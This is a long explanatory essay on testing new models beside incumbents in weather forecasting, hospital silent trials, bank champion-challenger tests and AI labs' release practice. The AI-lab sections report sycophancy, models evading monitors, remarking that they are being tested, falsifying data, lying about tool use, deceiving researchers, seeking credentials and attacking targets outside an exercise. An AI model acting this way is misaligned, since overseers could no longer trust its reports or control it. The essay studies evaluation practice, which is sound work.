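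They compared ensembles instead, using two learned ones from Google, GenCast and FGN. The first row of the table uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not).

| Heat records over land | ECMWF ensemble | Same, statistically corrected | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
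| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records that occurred for every 100 forecast | 148 | 72 | about 95 | 97 |

These models beat the physics ensemble at forecasting record heat, even if they have a ceiling. FGN's lead on the Brier score shrinks by more than half against the corrected ensemble, which is the stricter comparison because weather services usually correct their forecasts before issuing them. The study covers only heat in a single year.

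Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN forecast location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. Yet FGN and GenCast still tended to underestimate peak winds. Their winds remained close to those in ERA5, which underestimates cyclones, even though developers had fine-tuned both models on ECMWF's operational analyses. Probabilistic training had therefore not removed a bias already in the data.

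Average scores would not have shown this. In an earlier set of storms, GenCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 scored about the same worldwide, and GenCast scored 3–5% better around cyclones for most of the forecast. Yet GenCast's peak wind forecasts were less accurate than FourCastNet 3's for about the first six days. The study started from storms that had formed, so it can't show how often the models predict storms that never happen.

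### Cheap candidates that still need the incumbent

The AIGFS uses 0.3% of the GFS's computing, so running it in parallel for a year takes about as much computing as running the GFS for one day. The National Weather Service refused NAM users a year of overlap because it lacked computing power and bandwidth, and a learned model removes most of the computing problem. NOAA's model makes a 16-day forecast in under four minutes on one GPU node, so rerunning a 90-day winter with four forecasts a day would take about 24 hours, whereas EMC's reruns of GFS version 16 would have needed seven weeks or more. With a learned model, EMC could rerun a full winter after every repair, which it did not do for GFS version 15.

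However, a test on past weather is only fair if the model did not train on that weather. NOAA's analyses from the current GFS begin in March 2021, and version 1.1 of the AIGFS used four years of analyses for fine-tuning. If those are the same analyses, little more than a year is left for testing. Live running avoids this problem because the weather being forecast hasn't happened yet, but forecasters still need time to examine the results.

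Keeping the old model running also makes a regression in the new one less harmful. A hurricane forecaster can take the track from the AIGFS and the intensity from the GFS, but only if she knows the AIGFS is weak on intensity. Adding a model therefore requires much the same published evidence as replacing one, even if launching it is less risky.

The learned models also can't yet do everything the physics systems do. The AIFS starts from the IFS's analysis, and the AIGEFS starts from the GEFS's initial conditions. Because the physics system supplies new starting conditions every six hours, the learned model's errors can't build up from one analysis to the next, as they can in EMC's full parallel runs. The live runs therefore show how well a learned model forecasts with the physics system's help. Before retiring the physics system, a weather service would need to run a candidate through the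 full six-hourly cycle on its own analyses, or test one that forecasts directly from observations. The first models of the second kind have begun to appear.

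## Silent trials in medicine and parallel tests in banking

Hospitals and banks test new models beside existing practice, but they learn less from the comparison than weather services do. A weather service can check a two-week forecast in two weeks, while a hospital may need years to learn whether a baby's kidney required surgery, and a bank may need as long to learn whether a borrower will repay. Treatment may also change the patient's outcome, and when a bank refuses a loan, nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

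### The silent trial, step by step

Hospitals call a shadow deployment of an AI tool a *silent trial*. The model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive. Researchers record the predictions but hide them from the clinicians, who treat everyone as usual. Once the outcomes are known, the researchers compare them with the predictions. The hospital then decides whether to let clinicians use the tool, normally in a clinical trial first.

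*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of this kind at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses early ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor urine drainage, to estimate the probability that they will need surgery. Some cases clear up without treatment and others need surgery. To find out which, doctors repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may order tests that involve radiation, needles and a catheter. The model's estimates could spare some children those tests.

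From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on images from each clinic visit and later recorded whether the surgeons decided to operate. The table shows the results. *Sensitivity* is the share of kidneys needing surgery that the model flagged, and *specificity* is the share of the other kidneys that it cleared. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a kidney needing surgery a higher score than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

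| Test | Kidney scans (needing surgery) | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data held back for testing | A random fifth of 1,643 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 (136) | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans after the repair | 523 (136) | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | 711 (75) | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The team considered three possible causes: the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the development images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

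A test on the hospital's old images would have missed this fault, because those files were already in the format the model expected. The 0.85 result was not a fair measure either, because the team had used the same scans to search for a repair. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on new patients, which the model passed.

Even then, deciding whether to use the model clinically was difficult. Of the 711 scans in the second trial, 75 were of children who needed surgery. The model caught about 73 of these but also flagged about 290 others, so only one flagged scan in five was a true case. The evidence was also weaker than the number of scans suggests, because many children had several scans, and repeated scans of one child resemble each other. The 75 scans came from 28 patients. In girls the model's sensitivity was 100%, but that figure is based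 on six scans.

Hospitals may mean different things by a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that Tikhomirov and colleagues surveyed such trials the same year and found that terms and reporting varied widely and that there was no formal guidance. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) describes one version. The model's output stays out of the medical record while researchers check the model's performance across groups of patients and on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. They document the results before clinicians see any predictions.

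### What hidden predictions can't show

A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to a tool, because they never see its output. Surgeons in Toronto might use a low score to spare a child an invasive test. They might also order more tests for every flagged child, or learn that four in five flags are false and start ignoring them. Kwong and colleagues asked families and staff for their opinions of the tool, which helped with its design, but those opinions don't show what people will do with it.

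The outcome can also depend on clinicians' decisions. In the Toronto trial, a kidney counted as obstructed if the patient had surgery. If a surgeon operated on a kidney that would have recovered without surgery, a prediction of obstruction still counted as correct. Hiding the predictions kept the model from influencing the surgeons, but the trial still measured agreement with their decisions.

Treatment causes a worse problem when it prevents the event that the model predicts. Suppose a hospital uses one model to warn staff about patients who are likely to deteriorate, and silently tests two possible replacements. Of 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate unless someone intervenes. The current model's warnings lead staff to treat 50 of them in time, and the other 50 deteriorate. Candidate A identifies 45 of the patients who were treated in time and 45 of those who deteriorated. Candidate B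 identifies the same 45 who deteriorated but none of those who were treated in time. Each candidate also raises 60 false alarms.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in danger whom it flags | 90 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Sensitivity measured in the silent trial | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 45 of 150 (30%) | 45 of 105 (43%) |

Based on these measurements, the hospital would choose B. If B replaced the incumbent, nobody would receive a warning about the 50 patients who had been surviving because of the old model's warnings. The county that salts its roads can avoid this mistake by scoring models on air temperature, which salt doesn't change, but hospitals have fewer outcomes that treatment doesn't affect.

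*AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends measuring a more immediate outcome that correlates with the one that matters. For the deterioration model, this might be a blood result from a sample taken before treatment began. The paper also recommends *off-policy evaluation*, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened under different decisions. This works only if doctors sometimes treated similar patients differently. A hospital needs a prospective trial, preferably randomised, to learn whether patients do better when clinicians use the tool, and such trials are expensive. The silent trial is still worth running first, because randomising patients to a tool that flags everyone would be wasteful and dangerous.

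### Updates that the regulator approves in advance

A tool that passes these tests may later change. In the United States, a maker that significantly changes a medical device generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *AEGIS* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised over 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that makers generally lock the models after authorisation.

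A *predetermined change control plan* lets a maker agree on future updates with the FDA when it first applies. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It keeps the three-part plan that FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail:

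- the description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker may make, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another manufacturer's scanner;
- the modification protocol says how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update;
- the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

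Under the 2024 edition, the maker should compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. This guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. The maker should also promise to record any failure to meet the criteria and to withhold the update that failed. It may retest if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable for a broken test computer, but the maker decides what caused the failure.

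Under the plan, the updated device must keep its intended use, and changing the plan itself will generally require a new application. If a maker departs from the plan, the FDA can treat the device as illegal to sell. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) adds that a plan doesn't let a model keep learning on its own without limits or let a maker replace the model however it likes. Under the guidance, makers should also state whether test data will come from past or future patients, but neither is required, so a maker can have an update approved without any live run.

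Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one of these plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

One of the few published upgrades under such a plan is version 2 of Fibresolve, software that examines CT scans for a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Version 2 adds to the authorised version 1 a second neural network that also takes account of age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 past patients. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker.

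| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The two versions disagreed on 10 patients. The totals imply that version 2 was right on eight of them and version 1 on two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 11% of the time, so the test did not establish that version 2 is better. It did show that version 2 is non-inferior by the plan's margin of 10 percentage points. That margin is generous for a tool that detects 41% of cases, since 10 points is about eight of the 83 patients. But version 2 would also have passed with a margin of two points, because the confidence intervals ruled out losses of more than 1.2 points in sensitivity and 0.5 in specificity.

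Version 2 misjudged only two of the 222 patients whom version 1 had judged correctly, a negative flip rate of 0.9%. This is partly because version 2 combines the new network with the old one, and uses the old one alone when a patient's lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300. A developer that wants few regressions can therefore build the old model into the new one, but then has to maintain both.

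However, the data came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018, so the test couldn't reveal a problem with current image files, like the one in Toronto. Doctors had performed a surgical lung biopsy on 94.7% of the patients. A biopsy makes the diagnosis more reliable, but doctors usually order one only if scans leave them uncertain, so the test largely excludes patients who never needed one.

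### Champion and challenger in banking

Banks call the incumbent the *champion* and the candidate the *challenger*. In a silent *champion-challenger test*, both models score every loan application, but the bank uses only the champion's scores to make decisions. In a live test, the bank uses the challenger's scores for a random share of applications, which makes it an A/B test.

US bank regulators described how to score such a comparison in their 2011 guidance on models, known as SR 11-7. OCC (2011), the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, calls the method *parallel outcomes analysis*. The bank compares the forecasts of the original and adjusted models with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model does not outperform the original, it probably needs further changes, or even a complete redesign, before it replaces the original. This standard is stricter than the FDA's non-inferiority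 test and than ECMWF's rules, which allow an upgrade that leaves the scores unchanged.

The guidance also said that validation should generally be done by people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result. They should have the authority to challenge the developers, and the OCC suggested that one sign of their influence is that the bank has changed models because of their findings. Banks should also record *overrides*, cases in which staff reject the model's output. If overrides keep improving the results, the model probably needs revision.

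If loans run for three years, a bank needs at least that long to finish comparing two models. The OCC advised banks to start tracking early-warning measures soon after launch and still do the full comparison later. For loans, these measures might include missed first payments. The OCC also warned that models can look too good in calm economic times. A three-year test that contains no recession doesn't show how a model would perform in one.

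The guidance, which FDIC (2024) also hosts, asked banks to use their own outcomes to monitor the performance of models they buy, and to plan for when the vendor stops supplying them.

The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still calls for comparing predictions with outcomes, but the section on these comparisons no longer mentions the parallel test. Banks choose their own methods. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

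The new principles cover conventional machine learning, including learned credit scores. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls. A bank that replaces the language model behind its customer service therefore has less specific federal guidance on model testing than one that adjusts its credit score. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

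### The loans that nobody made

A bank can learn whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the champion and the challenger would each approve 700.

| Applicants | Number | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 640 | 32 |
| Only the champion approves | 60 | 9 |
| Only the challenger approves | 60 | Unknown |
| Neither approves | 240 | Unknown |

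The champion's loans produce 41 defaults, a rate of 5.9%. The challenger would have avoided nine of these defaults but approved 60 other loans. Its default rate would have been 4.6% if all 60 borrowers had repaid and 13.1% if none had. The challenger is better only if fewer than nine of the 60 would have defaulted, and a silent test can't show whether that's true, however long it runs. The last row doesn't affect the comparison because neither model would have approved those loans.

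Ignoring the missing outcomes makes the challenger look good. Among the loans the bank made, those the challenger would also have approved have a default rate of 5.0%, lower than the champion's 5.9%. But a challenger that also approved all 300 refused applicants would get the same 5.0%. The same problem arises at every step when testing language-model agents, because nobody sees the results of an action that the candidate proposed but the incumbent did not take.

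The bank could estimate the missing outcomes from similar borrowers, but this assumes that the champion's refusals contain no useful information, which is part of what the bank is trying to find out. Suppose approved applicants with the same challenger scores defaulted 8% of the time. That rate would imply about five defaults among the 60, and the challenger would perform better than the champion. But the champion may have refused these people because of something the challenger's score doesn't reflect, such as a recent missed payment. If their true default rate is 20%, 12 would default and the challenger would perform worse.

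Credit bureau data, which the OCC mentioned as a source of comparison, may show how some refused applicants managed loans from other lenders. Overrides provide a few more outcomes if staff approved people whom the champion had refused. Neither group is a random sample, because another lender may have taken only the safest applicants and staff presumably had a reason for each exception. The other lender may also have charged a different interest rate.

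The most reliable method is to lend to a random sample of the disputed applicants. If the bank lends to 20 of them and two default, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 1% to 32%. That is far too wide for a useful comparison with the 15% default rate (nine in 60) on the loans that only the champion would approve. If the true rate is 10%, the bank needs about 360 such loans for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 15%. At 60 disputed applicants per thousand, that takes 6,000 applications, even if the bank lends to every disputed applicant. The bank must then wait to see whether the loans are repaid.

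In such a test, about 36 of the 360 borrowers would default, hurting their own finances as well as the bank's. The bank can limit the harm by keeping these loans small and capping their number, but small loans may be easier to repay, so the result might not hold for larger ones.

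## How AI laboratories approve model upgrades today

AI laboratories replace their models more often than weather services do. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the related GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The leading laboratories publish test results and policies on severe risks, but none appears to require running the old and new models in parallel on the same live requests before a switch.

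### From stored questions to a staged release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved ordinary ChatGPT updates in spring 2025. Developers tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one candidate. They ran the candidate on stored questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding ("offline tests"), and experienced staff talked to it to see how it behaved ("vibe checks"). Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, though more to track progress than to stop a release. Finally, a small number of users got the candidate in an A/B test, and staff looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage, and choices between two answers shown side by side.

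For its most powerful models, OpenAI also tests whether they could help with severe harms such as cyberattacks, and brings in outside testers. It publishes results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two further gates that Astra had to pass before staff could widely use it as a coding agent: alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within what its users and developers want, and then a period of restricted use. An automatic monitor watches the model whenever it uses tools and alerts people who can stop the job.

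Astra's public release began with selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) that the government had asked to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns.

| Step at OpenAI | Do both models get the same live inputs? | Can a loss block the release? | What the public sees |
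|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Same inputs, but stored ones | Yes, on safety; since May 2025 also on behaviour | Selected scores |
| Staff use | No; staff hold their own conversations | Yes, under the 2025 changes | Little |
| Outside testers | No; they set their own tasks | They report, and OpenAI decides | Summaries |
| Replay of past conversations | Same inputs, but past ones | OpenAI considers the results | Overall rates |
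| A/B test | Live inputs, but mostly from different users | OpenAI decides | Little |
| Staged release | No; early users get the candidate | OpenAI can halt it | The timetable |
| Monitoring and rollback | No; only the model in service | Too late to block, but can lead to a rollback | Accounts of some incidents |

The side-by-side answers come closest to a parallel run. If each version wrote one of the answers, both have responded to the same live message. But this isn't a shadow deployment, because the user reads both answers, and her choice shows only which one she preferred.

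At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on severe risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to AI News. OpenAI's policy lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision on severe risks. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, calls for a safety review before launch once a model reaches certain capability thresholds.

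These policies set absolute limits on danger. A candidate can stay within those limits and still do worse than the incumbent at many things, so the policies don't replace a scorecard that compares the two.

The three companies also differ in when they publish model documentation. OpenAI and Anthropic usually release a system card with a major model, whereas Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google often offers a new model as a preview while the stable one remains available, which gives developers time to compare them.

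In a September 2025 incident report, Anthropic also described using small canary groups, and said it normally relied on them along with benchmarks and spot checks. These checks had missed three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse from August. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on the live system.

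### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure involved *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, newer data, and what ChatGPT remembered about each user.

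The offline tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but OpenAI had no launch test for it and had not explicitly asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts.

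The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

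In that first account, OpenAI blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In its longer account of 2 May, it explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Since the A/B test also used these ratings, it probably favoured the same agreeable answers that training had encouraged. Similarly, weather models trained to minimise squared error have an advantage when they are scored on squared error.

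Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the human testers. But a company can't cancel every launch that someone has a bad feeling about. The doubts would have been easier to weigh if the testers had been asked more specific questions, as when EMC asked forecasters to rate thunderstorm energy separately.

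OpenAI then promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to staff's hands-on checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a candidate before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it said it would now announce even small updates and list their known limitations, as ECMWF does with its known forecasting issues.

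### Accepted losses and a cancelled launch

OpenAI releases models even when they do worse than their predecessors on some tests. For GPT-5.2, launched in December 2025, OpenAI published a table of safety scores on difficult prompts drawn from real use. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before answering, matched or beat its predecessor in all eleven categories. The quicker GPT-5.2 Instant improved in five, got worse in five and stayed the same in one.

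| Share of answers judged safe | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 89.7% | 80.2% |
| Harassment | 83.6% | 77.0% |
| Illicit activity | 85.3% | 82.7% |
| Mental health | 88.3% | 99.5% |

On the prompts about hate, the share of unsafe answers nearly doubled, from 10.3% to 19.8%. Everyday rates would be much lower because OpenAI chose prompts that its models handled badly. Scores also vary somewhat between runs. Even so, an increase of nearly ten points warrants the kind of explanation that ECMWF gives for red cells.

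OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra respects safety limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol but is harder to monitor. Its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and when researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway and extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. A forecaster can correct for a weather model that always predicts temperatures that are too low, but when an AI model is harder to monitor, its other faults are harder to find.

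On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, who heads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) lists faults including ignoring instructions, trying to deceive researchers and acting beyond assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

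The cancelled launch is good evidence that a model's behaviour can now block a release at OpenAI. In early 2025, the company used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Cancelling was also relatively easy for OpenAI, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and stayed in service, and a later candidate, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. One cancelled launch doesn't show how large a loss has to be before OpenAI stops a release.

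### Outside testers and embedded assessors

Outside testers usually have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at one of Astra's higher reasoning settings, 41.1% of samples contained remarks that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

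The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. More explicit instructions reduced this to 2 of 500.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late for some dangers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. Apollo wants assessors to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

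Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, another testing organisation, access of roughly this kind. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine controls during training, tests and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

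Transluce's task resembles the independent validation that bank regulators recommended in 2011, because people who didn't build the tests will judge whether they measure the right things. But the assessors report their findings and don't approve releases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Because of the limits, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

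### Withdrawing a model and keeping a fixed version

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users objected, some because they were attached to the old model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

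Developers who build products on these models get more protection. They can request a dated version, such as GPT-4o from 6 August 2024, and keep using it until the laboratory retires it. In 2025, Anthropic promised them at least 60 days' notice of a retirement. Google promised two weeks' notice before changing which model its "latest" label referred to. OpenAI sets dates case by case and gave three months' notice for one version of GPT-4o in November 2025. For comparison, users of the US regional weather models had access to data from the replacement for 83 days.

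Fixed model versions let a customer run a shadow deployment of the new version beside the old one, although a fixed version's behaviour can still change, as Anthropic's infrastructure faults showed. A company with 20,000 requests a day would collect 600,000 pairs of answers in 30 days, at roughly twice the usual cost if the two versions have similar prices. The company has to finish the comparison before the laboratory retires the old version.

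### Replaying past conversations

The laboratories' nearest published equivalent to shadow running is a retrospective run on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, and remove identifying details.
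2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the candidate write the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model counts known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, which gives a forecast of how often each will occur after launch.
5. After the launch, researchers make the same count on real conversations and check the forecast.

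The last step is to compare the forecasts with what happened, which meteorologists call verification. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four launches between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Their other forecasts were retrospective.

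OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across these launches was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty. Among 13 rates of disallowed content that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change for 12, and the usual tests did so for 7.

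For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate of misbehaviour would stay the same as with the previous model was about as accurate overall as the replay. The replay was more accurate on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, it was more accurate on 8, but nobody can identify those kinds until after the launch.

The largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the model was the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the method. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not fully reproduce the live system. Without that mismatch,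 the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The real rates also varied a lot during a single deployment, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Replaying the same conversations through both models keeps this variation out of the comparison, just as running two weather models on the same dates does.

Coding agents are harder to replay because they change files and contact other systems. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using a copy of the files as they were at the time. It tested GPT-5.5 this way on about 120,000 of its employees' past coding tasks. The model misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI later released it.

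OpenAI made a paired comparison of its candidate model, GPT-6 Astra, and the predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by replaying 54,218 tasks through both. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally prone to it, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did, which was a regression.

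Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the replay would make it look safer than it is. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks on which neither model had shown suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

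Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 of them, Williams and colleagues were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. OpenAI estimates that its replay can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so it still needs separate tests for rare, severe failures.

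## Where shadow running fails for language models and agents

A company that sends its live requests to both an incumbent and a candidate language model can collect hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers in a month. Most requests to a chat assistant, however, have no later outcome to score the answers against. A weather service can check two forecasts against the actual weather, but no later event will show which of two explanations of a tenancy agreement was better.

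### Scoring answers that have no outcome

Comparing 600,000 pairs of answers by hand would take 20,000 hours at two minutes a pair, so companies often use a *model judge*, a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs that experts had already compared, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. But two people tossing coins would also agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance:

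κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If both verdicts were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.70, but Norman and colleagues found only about 0.48. The difference probably comes largely from ties, because their raw percentage leaves out pairs that the experts called equal.

The best judges did much better on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, than on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88 on JudgeBench and 0.49 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place among the judges on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. A company therefore can't choose a judge from a general ranking and has to test judges on its own kind of task.

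Low agreement between a model judge and human experts can reflect disagreement among the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge and human experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. With only ten pairs of reports, this is weak evidence that the judge was good, but it shows that for some questions there may be little expert consensus to match.

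Judges also have biases. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. It was also one of the most consistent judges, so repeating the test would not have exposed this bias, but showing each pair in both orders does. A bias towards longer answers, which earlier studies had found to be large, was tiny in all 21 judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites findings that judges favour their own writing, perhaps because it is familiar. A company that uses the incumbent as the judge might therefore partly be measuring how much the candidate writes like the incumbent.

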